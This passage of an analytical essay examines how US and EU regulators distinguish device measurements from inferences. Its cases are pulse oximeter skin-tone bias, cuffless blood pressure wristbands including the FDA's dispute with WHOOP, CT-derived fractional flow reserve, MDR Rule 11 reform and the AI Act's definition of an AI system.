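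A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A laboratory can determine that share from a sample of arterial blood, but drawing the sample is slow and painful. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, calls the oximeter's reading an "indirect measure" of arterial oxygen saturation.

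The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood that is rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than blood that is short of it. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but at a nearly constant rate, whereas the arteries swell with every heartbeat. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part, and then compares the two colours:

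R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

To convert R to an oxygen saturation, makers ask healthy volunteers to breathe air with less and less oxygen, take arterial blood at each stage, and fit a curve relating R to the saturation measured in the blood. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25 × R, so an R of 0.6 gives 95%. The 110 and the 25 are fitted to how light passed through the volunteers' fingers, not derived from a law of physics. If someone's finger scatters light differently, so that R is 0.12 lower at the same saturation, that person's readings will be 3 percentage points too high.

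Dividing by the steady part should cancel the effect of skin pigment. But according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin, and later found that the error was largest at saturations below 80%.

In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues looked for the same error in hospital records. They paired oximeter readings with arterial samples taken from the same patient within ten minutes and counted cases of *occult hypoxaemia*, in which the oximeter showed 92–96% but the arterial saturation was below 88%. At the University of Michigan Hospital this happened in 88 of 749 pairs from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the condition of the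 heart and circulation hardly changed them.

The study is limited by its use of self-reported race rather than measured skin colour. Doctors also tend to order arterial samples for patients they are worried about, so the 11.7% figure can't be generalised to everyone who wears a pulse oximeter. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled devices from many makers. In its own laboratory tests of one maker's oximeters, readings from Black and white volunteers were almost equally accurate. This is good evidence that the gap is not inevitable, although it is easier to get accurate readings from healthy volunteers with warm hands than from intensive care patients. An FDA panel in 2022 also attributed part of the gap to other factors, such as poor circulation.

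Other hospital records show the same pattern:

- In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, occult hypoxaemia appeared in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% from white children. The oximeters read too high in both groups, by 4.3 and 3.5 points on average.
- *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study by Burnett and colleagues of about 151,000 readings. The average error was close to zero in every group, but its standard deviation was 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for white patients.
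- *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* covers general wards in US veterans' hospitals. If a white patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood sample, staff could be fairly confident in a later normal reading. For Black patients, the earlier agreement was less reassuring.

The veterans' study matters most for the argument that people can check a measurement case by case. A nurse can check the clip against a blood sample in the morning, but the result is a less reliable guide to the afternoon for some patients than for others. It is less clear how much harm this causes. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that occult hypoxaemia is likely more common in Black patients but that the evidence on its clinical effects is too thin for firm conclusions.

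The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten people, two of them with dark skin. According to MedTech Dive, the January 2025 draft raises this to at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The draft also recommends a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) below 3%, with a margin for chance, and a separate comparison of light and dark skin, according to Medical Brief.

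The separate comparison is necessary because a device can meet the error limit in every group and still miss low oxygen far more often in one of them. Suppose an oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in everyone, but its readings are correct on average in people with light skin and average 2 points too high in people with dark skin. Its root mean square error is 2.0 in the first group and 2.8 in the second, below the limit in both. If the true saturation is 87%, it will show 92% or more in about 0.6% of readings from the first group and about 7% from the second.

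The draft is still not final, and Taylor reports that finishing it is only a second-tier priority for the FDA in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Some makers already mention skin tone when advertising their results. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That is well under the proposed limit, but a single combined figure does not show how the groups compare.

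### Blood pressure from the wrist

To measure blood pressure, a cuff squeezes the arm until the artery closes and then slowly loosens. The cuff's pressure when blood begins to flow again is the systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading.

A cuffless wristband shines light into the skin and records how the returning light varies with each heartbeat. The recording can be used to estimate blood pressure because higher pressure stiffens the arteries, which makes the pulse wave travel faster and changes its shape. But arteries also stiffen with age, and the signal varies with temperature and how tightly the band fits. Makers therefore train a model on data from people who wore the band and also took cuff readings. Many also ask each new wearer for a few cuff readings as a starting point.

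When a wristband starts from a cuff reading, its accuracy is hard to judge. The international standard for automatic cuffs allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), with a standard deviation of up to 8. If wearers' resting pressures vary around their starting values with a standard deviation of 7, a wristband that repeated each wearer's starting value every day, without using its sensor, would meet the standard. But it would miss all the changes in pressure that monitoring is meant to detect.

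The FDA tries to close this gap for medical products in its draft *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (23 January 2026). It recommends testing a device just after set-up, during and at the end of the period for which the maker promises accuracy, and after changes in blood pressure. The test after changes should include many readings at least 15 mmHg above and below the starting systolic value. The basic study should have at least 85 adults, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. Microsoft's Aurora Project had used tests with a similar aim. The FDA told MDedge it understood that their purpose was to find out whether a device uses the patient's current physiology or relies on its calibration.

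### The dispute over WHOOP

In 2025 WHOOP, a US company that sells a fitness wristband, began giving members a daily estimate of their blood pressure through a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, without FDA authorisation. WHOOP argued that the feature was not a medical device because Congress had excluded software that is for maintaining a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, rejected this. The agency argued that a blood pressure value is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the FDA's position, and the agency had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also denied that the function was low-risk, because someone with hypertension might see a falsely low value at home, dismiss a high value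 at the clinic as nerves, and go untreated.

WHOOP showed a daily range and a midpoint instead of a single value at one moment. The FDA replied that this made no difference, and noted in a footnote that ordinary blood pressure devices also typically give an estimate with inherent uncertainty. The FDA therefore still treated a number as a measurement when it was called an "estimate".

WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, insisted that the company's blood pressure feature "isn't a medical device". In Athletech News' *FDA Warns Whoop on Blood Pressure*, he says that the company invited the FDA to review the science but that the agency declined to look at all the details. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025) places the product in a grey area between step counters and tools that analyse heart arrhythmias.

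Six months later the FDA changed its policy. Under its *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, a product that uses non-invasive sensing to "estimate, infer, or output" blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose may count as a low-risk wellness product. The maker must intend it only for wellness, must not present it as a substitute for an authorised device, and must have validated any values that mimic those used in clinics. The product must not guide clinical action. One of the FDA's new examples is a wristband that derives blood pressure from light, much like WHOOP's. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the guidance as a departure from the FDA's 2025 position.

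The dispute ended on 17 June 2026. The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) states that the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", and cites both the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. It doesn't list the changes.

The person who dismisses a high reading at the clinic is in the same danger under either policy. The FDA now sees the risk mainly in what the maker claims, whereas in 2025 it saw the risk in the number itself. The new rule is easier to follow and enforce because a maker can control its claims. But wearers already used the feature for their hypertension when WHOOP told them not to, and the January guidance gives no reason to expect them to stop.

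A demanding validation condition could make up for this, but the FDA said at a town hall on the guidance that there are no specific requirements for validation. A maker may rely on its own tests and need not publish them, though the agency may ask for a summary. WHOOP says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The size of the training set doesn't show whether the feature would detect a rise of 15 mmHg.

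Under the rules on notifications, a wellness product may tell its user when a value crosses a clinical threshold, such as 100 beats per minute at rest, and suggest seeing a doctor, but it should not show the threshold or name the condition. The software still infers something about the user's health, but the user has less information to question the inference.

Apple's watch, by contrast, uses pulse signals to warn wearers of possible hypertension without showing a blood pressure reading. The FDA cleared the feature as a medical device in September 2025. In Apple's validation study of more than 2,000 people, it flagged about 41% of those with hypertension and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others. These modest results show wearers that the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that they don't have hypertension. Apple had to publish error rates to support a feature that is openly an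 inference, yet WHOOP can display what looks like a measurement with less outside scrutiny.

For glucose, the guidance can also subject a measurement to stricter oversight than a recommendation based on it. The FDA does not consider a glucose sensor with tiny needles low-risk, because it pierces the skin, even if the maker sells it only to people without diabetes. But software that uses the sensor's readings to recommend what to eat may qualify as a wellness product.

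### Blood flow from a scan

*Fractional flow reserve* (FFR) helps cardiologists decide whether a narrowed artery in the heart needs a stent, a small tube that holds it open. The cardiologist threads a thin wire with a pressure sensor from the wrist or groin into the artery and gives a drug that makes blood flow as freely as possible. FFR is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure in the aorta, so pressures of 76 and 100 mmHg give an FFR of 0.76. At 0.80 or below, doctors generally conclude that the narrowing restricts blood flow enough to consider treatment.

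Software can produce an FFR without the wire. It builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries from a CT scan. It uses the mass of the heart muscle to estimate how much blood the heart needs at rest, and the size of the arteries to estimate how strongly the smallest vessels downstream resist flow. It then lowers this resistance by an assumed amount to imitate the drug, which the patient never receives. Finally, it solves the equations of fluid flow to calculate the pressure at every point. The result, such as 0.76, looks the same as one measured with the wire.

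Nørgaard and colleagues compared the two methods in 254 patients in 2014. The software put 86% of arteries on the same side of 0.80 as the wire measurement did, and the difference between the two values had a standard deviation of about 0.07. The software correctly cleared 79% of patients who had no restricted flow, compared with 34% for doctors who looked at the scan alone.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to a particular result, though. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computed Tomography–Derived Fractional Flow Reserve* (Cook et al., 2017) pooled five studies with 908 arteries. The software and the wire agreed on 82% of the arteries overall. They agreed on 98% when the software's estimate was above 0.90, but on only 46% when it was between 0.70 and 0.80. More than half of the arteries that the software put just below the threshold were therefore above it when measured with the wire.

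The standard deviation alone would not have predicted this. If a reading of 0.76 has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.07, the chance that the true value is above 0.80 is about 28%. The observed figure is higher partly because most arteries in such studies are above 0.80, so a result just below 0.80 is more likely to come from a healthy artery with a bad estimate. The meaning of a reading therefore depends on who gets scanned, as with a diagnostic test.

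The software is a device under the FDA's criteria because it analyses an image. The agency also treats its result as a specific diagnostic output, which is reasonable, although the result is expressed as a measurement and doctors can check it against a measured value.

### Is every measurement an inference?

Some philosophers of science would say that these devices differ from a thermometer only in degree. In *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), Eran Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the height of a mercury column, from the measurement outcome, such as a temperature of 38.2 °C. Working out the temperature from the height requires a model of how the instrument works, including how mercury expands and what else might affect the height. On this account, calibration means building and testing such a model, and every measurement outcome is an inference from an indication.

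The pressure wire also relies on estimation. Doctors use it to assess blood flow, but it measures two pressures, and their ratio represents the ratio of flows only if the drug has minimized the resistance of the small vessels.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a simulation can be a measurement. Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some simulations are, since ordinary measurement also relies heavily on models. Wendy Parker's *Computer Simulation, Measurement, and Data Assimilation* (2017) argues that a simulation alone is not a measurement, but that its results can be measurement outcomes if it is part of a process that starts with an instrument interacting with the thing being measured. CT-derived FFR arguably meets this condition, because the scanner examined the patient's arteries. Its weak point is the assumed response to the drug, for which the scan provides no direct evidence.

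Tal's account of how instruments work is convincing, but it doesn't imply that a regulator should treat all readings alike. If every reading depends on a model, a regulator can ask how well that model has been tested for the person being measured. The regulator can largely answer this by checking for a traceable reference, a stated uncertainty that applies to the individual, and an error that is stable across groups of people.

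| Device | Traceable reference | Uncertainty for the individual | Stable error across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | Yes, arterial blood | Average error in the manual, none on the screen | No for many devices in hospital use, better for some makes in the laboratory |
| Wellness wristband for blood pressure | Available, but the maker need not document the link | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
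| FFR from a CT scan | Yes, the pressure wire | Known for ranges of results, and poor just below 0.80 | Uncertain, especially in patients with diseased small vessels |

A reference exists in all three cases, so the first test does the least to distinguish them. It still reveals one weakness of wristbands. If the wearer supplies the starting value using a cheap cuff and a badly placed arm, that cuff reading is part of the chain connecting the wristband to the reference, and its error carries into every later value.

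The oximeter fails mainly on the third test, and better trials and recalibration could fix it. The scan software fails mainly on the second and needs a clear warning on results near the threshold. The wristband is in a worse position than either, because it could fail any of the three tests without anyone outside the company noticing.

The three tests don't match the original distinction between measurement and inference. Software that classifies skin photographs could pass all three, with biopsies as the reference, and a wristband could fail them. The tests do separate predictions from other outputs, because nobody can obtain a reference value for a future event in time to correct the forecast. For all other outputs, the tests are a better basis for deciding how much oversight to require than whether the output looks like a reading.

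### What a single number hides

If a pulse oximeter has a root mean square error of 3 percentage points, about one reading in twenty is off by more than 6 points, even without bias. The user sees only a number such as "94%", with no range, so the reading looks certain in a way that a predicted 30% chance of low glucose does not.

Repeating the reading can make this worse. Suppose the random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the device also reads 2 points too high for this patient. Averaging 16 independent readings reduces the random error to 0.5 points but leaves the result 2 points too high. The nurse sees consistent numbers and has more reason to trust them, even though this patient's 2-point error remains.

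Even a range can mislead if nobody explains what it represents. WHOOP's daily range could describe how much the member's blood pressure varied or how uncertain the estimate was, and those call for different responses.

A nurse watching a dozen monitors needs alarms rather than a dozen intervals, so a device could show uncertainty only near a threshold, where it matters most. For the scan result of 0.76, the two-standard-deviation range is 0.62 to 0.90. A cardiologist who sees only 0.76 may proceed towards a stent, but seeing the range and knowing how often such results are wrong would give them good reason to check with the wire first.

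## European medical device law: informing, driving and treating

The FDA's criteria for decision support begin with the software's inputs, while European device law focuses on whether the output informs a clinician, drives the clinician's next step, or treats or diagnoses the patient. These categories resemble the progression from measurement to recommendation, and the European Commission has proposed writing two of them into law.

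The terms "informing", "driving" and "treating" come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators from the EU, the United States, Japan and other countries agree on common guidance. The Forum set them out in 2014 in N12, *"Software as a Medical Device"*, which covers medical software that is not part of a hardware device. N12 is not legally binding, but European authorities use it to help interpret their own law.

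### The Forum's grid

The Forum asks how much the software's information matters to a decision, and N12 allows three answers:

- Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will act on its output immediately or soon, for example because it detects a disease or controls the delivery of a drug.
- It *drives* clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. Predicting the risk of a disease, helping a doctor reach a diagnosis and picking up early signs all count.
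- It *informs* clinical management if it sets out options or gathers relevant information, and the output "will not trigger an immediate or near-term action".

The Forum also asks how serious the patient's situation is. In a critical situation, accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious one, accuracy is important to avoid needless interventions such as a biopsy, or timely action is important to limit lasting harm. Milder situations are non-serious. Together, the two answers determine the category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

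| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The grid is symmetrical, so both questions carry equal weight. Software that only informs in a critical situation falls in the same category as software that treats or diagnoses in a non-serious one.

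A program might read brain scans after a suspected stroke and tell the doctor whether the cause is a clot or a bleed. A clot-dissolving drug can save a patient with a clot but kill one with a bleed. The program is therefore diagnosing in a critical situation, which puts it in category IV.

Mara's forecast is harder to classify. A 30% chance of low glucose is a predicted risk, so the forecast drives clinical management. A deep low could leave her unconscious with nobody at home, so her situation is at least serious and arguably critical. That puts the forecast in category II or III. But Mara will act on it within minutes, and N12 associates near-term action with software that treats or diagnoses, which would put it in category III or IV. Two careful people could therefore classify the same forecast differently, one as II and the other as IV.

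The advice to eat 15 g would probably fall in the same cell as the forecast, because both lead to the same snack in the same half-hour. A list of treatment options only informs, so it ranks below a bare risk prediction, much as it did under the FDA's 2022 guidance. The Forum's scale ranks outputs by how directly they lead to action. It matches the ladder at the top, where software controls a drug, but differs from it further down.

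### Rule 11 and the separate limb for monitoring

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, sorts devices into class I (low risk), IIa, IIb and III (high risk). Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. For the other classes they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks the device before the maker may CE-mark and sell it. The class also determines how often the notified body samples the documentation and how often the maker must report. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation. A maker cannot leave this system by documenting the basis of its advice, although it sometimes can in the United States.

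Rule 11 of the MDR assigns software to a class:

- Information for decisions: software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Monitoring: software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if it monitors vital parameters that could vary in a way that puts the patient in immediate danger.
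- All other software is in class I.

European law comes closest to a lighter rule for measurement in Rule 11, under which software that only monitors can't go above class IIb, while software that supports decisions can reach class III. Both kinds start at class IIa and move up if the danger to the patient is greater.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, interprets the rule in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. It reserves the part on monitoring for software that makers intend only for monitoring. If the maker of a heart rate monitor says that doctors will use the trend to choose a treatment, the part on decisions applies as well, and the software goes in the stricter class. The Group reads the part on decisions so broadly that it covers nearly all medical device software.

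The guidance also translates the Forum's grid into European classes. Category IV becomes class III, category III becomes class IIb, and categories II and I both become class IIa. None of the nine cells leads to class I.

Three of the Group's examples show how little the kind of output matters. Software that reads the scans of acute stroke patients is in class III. An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and alerts a doctor is in class IIb. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a particular gene mutation is in class IIa, the lowest of the three, though it is the only one that makes a recommendation. This is odd on the wording of Rule 11 alone, since the wrong chemotherapy can kill. But under the grid, a list of options only informs a decision, and software that informs decisions in a critical situation is in class IIa.

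The law does distinguish automatic action from advice. Under Rule 22, a device that treats the patient is in class III if it contains a diagnostic function that largely determines the treatment. A pump that automatically stops Mara's insulin based on her readings would be in this class.

### Class I devices that measure

The MDR has one provision specifically for measurement. The maker of a class I device with a measuring function, such as a glass thermometer, needs a notified body as well as its own declaration, but only for the aspects that concern metrology. The notified body examines how the maker ensures that the thermometer reads accurately. It doesn't review the evidence on what a doctor should do about a fever. The maker must also state the limits of accuracy and use legal units.

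Within class I, measurement is regulated more strictly than inference or advice. Suppose an app uses a phone's camera to measure how far a sprained knee bends and then suggests exercises. If the app were in class I and the accuracy of the angle mattered for safety, a notified body would check the angle measurement, but no one outside the company would check the exercises.

This reverses the ladder because, as with testing a potassium reading before sale, one comparison with a reference serves every later user. Reviewing the exercises would require a trial, which may not be worth its cost for a sprain.

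For now the provision mostly concerns simple hardware. Electronic thermometers and most other powered sensors that monitor vital processes are already in higher classes under a different rule, and Rule 11 leaves hardly any software in class I. If a reform moved more software into class I, the provision would start to affect apps.

### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December, aims to reform the MDR. The Commission had just evaluated the MDR and found that it made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. About 90% of the companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and the Commission worries that some will withdraw products or launch them late, which would also harm patients.

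For software, the Commission wants classes to reflect "actual clinical risk" and to avoid automatically raising the class where the effect on patients is limited, according to slides that IMDRF (2026) published in March. The new Rule 11 would start from class I and move software up as follows:

- Class III: the output is for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or an irreversible deterioration.
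- Class IIb: the output is for a serious situation with a risk of causing a serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa: the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

Rule 11 would no longer have a separate provision for monitoring. It would list monitoring alongside diagnosis, treatment and prediction, so software used only for monitoring would no longer be capped at class IIb. This would replace the rule's only distinction favouring measurement with one based on how the output affects care.

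Commentators reading the same text disagree about how much software would end up in class I. The consultancy deGRANDSON expects the vast majority of stand-alone medical software to fall in that class, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all of it would stay in class IIa or higher.

The words "in a non-serious situation" are a problem because, taken literally, they put every output for a non-serious condition in class IIa. Outputs for critical and serious situations are in class IIa or higher, so none would be left in class I.

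A more generous reading is that the entries that mention only a situation cover only software that treats or diagnoses. This reading is probably right, because the proposal has a separate entry for software that drives clinical management in a critical situation, which would be pointless if the class III entry already covered all software for critical situations. If so, software for a non-serious situation is in class IIa only if it treats or diagnoses, and stays in class I if it drives or informs.

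The generous reading makes better sense of the text and fits the Commission's stated aim, but it changes only two of the nine cells in the current guidance. deGRANDSON's forecast would come true only if most medical software dealt with non-serious conditions. A cautious notified body could still insist on the literal reading, because the MDR requires manufacturers to apply the strictest rule that fits. Adding "to treat or diagnose" in three places would remove the doubt.

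### COCIR's objections

The fullest criticism of the draft is COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, published on 22 April 2026. COCIR is the European trade association for makers of medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT products, so its members would save money if more software moved to lower classes. Read literally, the draft does leave class I empty, as COCIR complains, and the Commission could easily have avoided this.

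COCIR also objects that "inform" and "drive" overlap. Under N12, informing means setting out options or aggregating information, and COCIR says it is unclear whether software must do both. Much software gives a single conclusion without options, and on a strict reading all of it drives clinical management. Mara's forecast, which could fit any of three categories, supports the objection. The FDA had similar difficulty with software that gives a single answer.

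COCIR then claims that this vague distinction between driving and informing would decide whether software stays in class I, but the proposed text does not support that. In a serious situation, both kinds of software are in class IIa. In a non-serious situation, both are in class I on the generous reading and in class IIa on the literal one. The distinction affects the class only in critical situations, where software that drives is in IIb and software that informs is in IIa, and a notified body is involved either way. On the generous reading, the disputed boundary of class I is between diagnosing a non-serious condition and helping a doctor to diagnose it.

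The complaint about wording is stronger, because the class depends on the *intended purpose*, the use that the maker declares in labels, instructions and marketing. The maker of the stroke program could write that the same code "diagnoses the type of stroke" (class III), "aids the doctor's diagnosis" (IIb) or "adds information to the radiologist's report" (IIa). A notified body might object that doctors act on the output within minutes, so it does not count as informing in the Forum's sense. No notified body reviews class I software, so a maker that understated what its software did would face questions only after the product was on sale.

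Finally, COCIR asks whether "risk of causing" refers to the output, the disease, the situation or the whole chain of events. Software usually harms people indirectly, when a doctor or patient acts on the output or fails to act, and one can imagine a fatal chain of events for almost any product. The objection is fair, but COCIR keeps the phrase in its own draft.

### Professional oversight as the test

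COCIR would drop "inform" and "drive" and ask whether a health professional oversees the output. The seriousness of the situation would still count.

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR argues that authorities can check oversight in practice by asking whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that person can reject or override it, and whether the review is clinically meaningful or merely formal. These questions are better than asking whether an output informs or drives, because an inspector could answer them by visiting a hospital.

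However, COCIR's proposed legal text omits these questions and refers only to output "intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight". This is again a statement of intended purpose, which the maker writes. The text would leave the definition of meaningful review to later guidance, although COCIR criticises the Commission for leaving its own key terms to guidance.

The stroke program shows what is at stake:

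| Text | Condition | Class of the stroke program |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11, with the 2025 guidance | Reads scans for treatment decisions | III |
| Commission's proposal, generous reading | Diagnoses the type of stroke | III |
| | Aids the doctor's diagnosis | IIb |
| | Adds information to the radiologist's report | IIa |
| COCIR's text | Nobody reviews the output before treatment | III |
| | A radiologist reviews it first | IIa |

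Under COCIR's text, a radiologist's review would lower the program by two classes and usually spare the maker a clinical investigation. Much of what COCIR's members sell is for professionals, so its rule would give the largest reductions to products like theirs.

Whether the reduction is justified depends on how many of the program's errors the radiologist catches. Suppose the program misreads 40 scans in 1,000. A radiologist who catches nine out of ten errors misses 4. A radiologist who catches only half, because they saw the program's answer first, misses 20. The program's class is the same in both cases. COCIR offers no evidence on which catch rate is more realistic.

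Under COCIR's rule, Mara's forecast would be in class IIb, or class III if her situation counts as critical, because nobody reviews it before she eats. That seems right for someone in her position. But COCIR also mentions a professional who monitors a device's performance and use over time. If her clinic reviewed her data monthly and that counted as oversight, the forecast would drop to class IIa, even though no professional would see any forecast in time to correct it.

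COCIR supports its test with a newer document from the Forum, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81. COCIR argues that the Commission should have followed N81, which puts more weight on control and oversight, instead of the outdated N12. But the Forum states that N81 supplements N12 without replacing it, and that N81 offers no guidance on classification. The Commission can therefore follow N12 without departing from the Forum's position.

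N81 gives COCIR some support on the substance. The Forum lists "the capacity for varied degrees of autonomy" among the risks specific to software, and it treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. A stroke program intended for a hospital with a radiologist on duty and the same program intended for an ambulance would then be two devices with different risks. Parasuraman and colleagues' distinction between what a system does and how much it does alone leads to the same conclusion. Neither the ladder nor N12's set of three terms distinguishes between the two programs.

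### The state of the reform

On 8 December 2026, the EU's health ministers agreed on a joint position on the proposal, according to SigmaLive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a Cypriot news report. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved its own version, which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The current Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the ministers agree on one text.

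TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, issued a statement, *Medizinprodukte*, on the day of the ministers' agreement. The association welcomes parts of the reform but warns that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements will leave gaps in safety. It would prefer lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality to lower requirements for everyone. Notified bodies are paid for these checks, so the association has as much commercial interest as COCIR, on the opposite side. Its proposal still deserves attention because it would base the burden on the maker's past performance, which neither the ladder nor N12 takes into account.

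The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) has asked the Commission to ensure that simplification does not compromise patient safety. The Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2026), wants stable legislation and more guidance on how the MDR and the AI Act fit together. It opposes loosening the AI Act's regulation of medical devices.

### Medical devices under the amended AI Act

A device's class also determines whether the AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is a *high-risk AI system* if the MDR requires a notified body to assess the device. This covers classes IIa, IIb and III. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of self-certified products, such as certain class I devices, may fall outside the high-risk category. Class I devices with a measuring function are an awkward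 case because a notified body assesses them, but only for metrology.

High-risk systems must meet the same requirements, including data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, whether they measure a tumour or recommend a drug. These requirements apply in addition to the MDR. In 2026, the medical technology industry lobbied hard to have them applied only through the MDR.

On 7 May, Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments to the AI Act that exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from its direct application. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) acknowledges that this was not the outcome the industry association sought. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

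Makers of medical devices that use AI have more time to prepare for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which will now start on 2 August 2028. Linklaters reports that they were due to start in August 2027. IAPP reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the Commission is to deal with overlaps between the AI Act and device law through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Council of the European Union accepts in a recital to the amendments that product laws sometimes already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does.

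Because the AI Act relies on the MDR's classes, a change to Rule 11 would affect obligations under both laws. Suppose an AI app helps a doctor choose a cream for mild eczema. The app is now in class IIa and will be a high-risk AI system from August 2028. On the generous reading of the Commission's proposal, it would move to class I, and its maker would no longer need a notified body or have to meet the high-risk duties, even if the AI Act itself stayed the same. On the literal reading, both requirements would still apply.

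The May agreement may not last, either. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also move the MDR to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly. If Parliament and the ministers accept that change, even the stroke program in class III would be regulated mainly under device law. The AI Act's requirements would apply to it only to the extent that the Commission wrote them into the MDR's rules.

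## What the EU AI Act counts as inference, from dashboards to emotion recognition

The AI Act's duties for AI systems apply to a product only if it contains an *AI system* as the Act defines it. Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. "Infers" has a wider meaning here than stating something that nobody has observed, so software that only measures may still fall under the Act, even though measurement is not on the list.

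### Learning how to produce an output

The main official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase. In the ordinary sense, a system infers during use, for example when it derives a blood pressure from a pulse signal. The Commission accepts that sense but reads "infers how" as a reference to the building phase, when machine learning or logic-based techniques supply the method for turning inputs into outputs. Whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends mainly on where its method came from. If an algorithm learned the method from data, the software is generally an AI system, whatever its output looks like.

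The other parts of the definition exclude very little. Software is autonomous enough if it generates the output by itself, even when a person types in the data. Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so freezing a model before sale doesn't exclude it.

On this reading, a wristband that estimates blood pressure with a model trained on cuff readings is an AI system, even if it displays only a number such as "128". That number counts as a prediction, one of the listed outputs, because the Commission defines a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A pulse oximeter also displays a number, but it probably falls under one of the Commission's exclusions because its makers fit a simple curve to data from volunteers' blood samples.

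In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the distinction with software that decides asylum claims. The software is an AI system if developers train it on data, but on their reading it is not one if it applies rules that people wrote, even though the refugee has just as much at stake. They cite the legal scholar Krönke, who argues that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems too, because these can be as opaque as AI.

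It is unclear whether software built on hand-written knowledge counts as AI under the Act. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that enable inference. Hermanns and colleagues point out that, taken broadly, this describes every program ever written. In its guidelines, the European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they encode doctors' knowledge and draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. But it later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference, so the maker of such a system could cite the guidelines to argue either way.

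### The sales dashboard and other exclusions

The Commission leaves four groups of software outside the definition:

- Basic data processing: software that follows fixed instructions, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. This group includes software that only describes data, tests hypotheses or draws charts.
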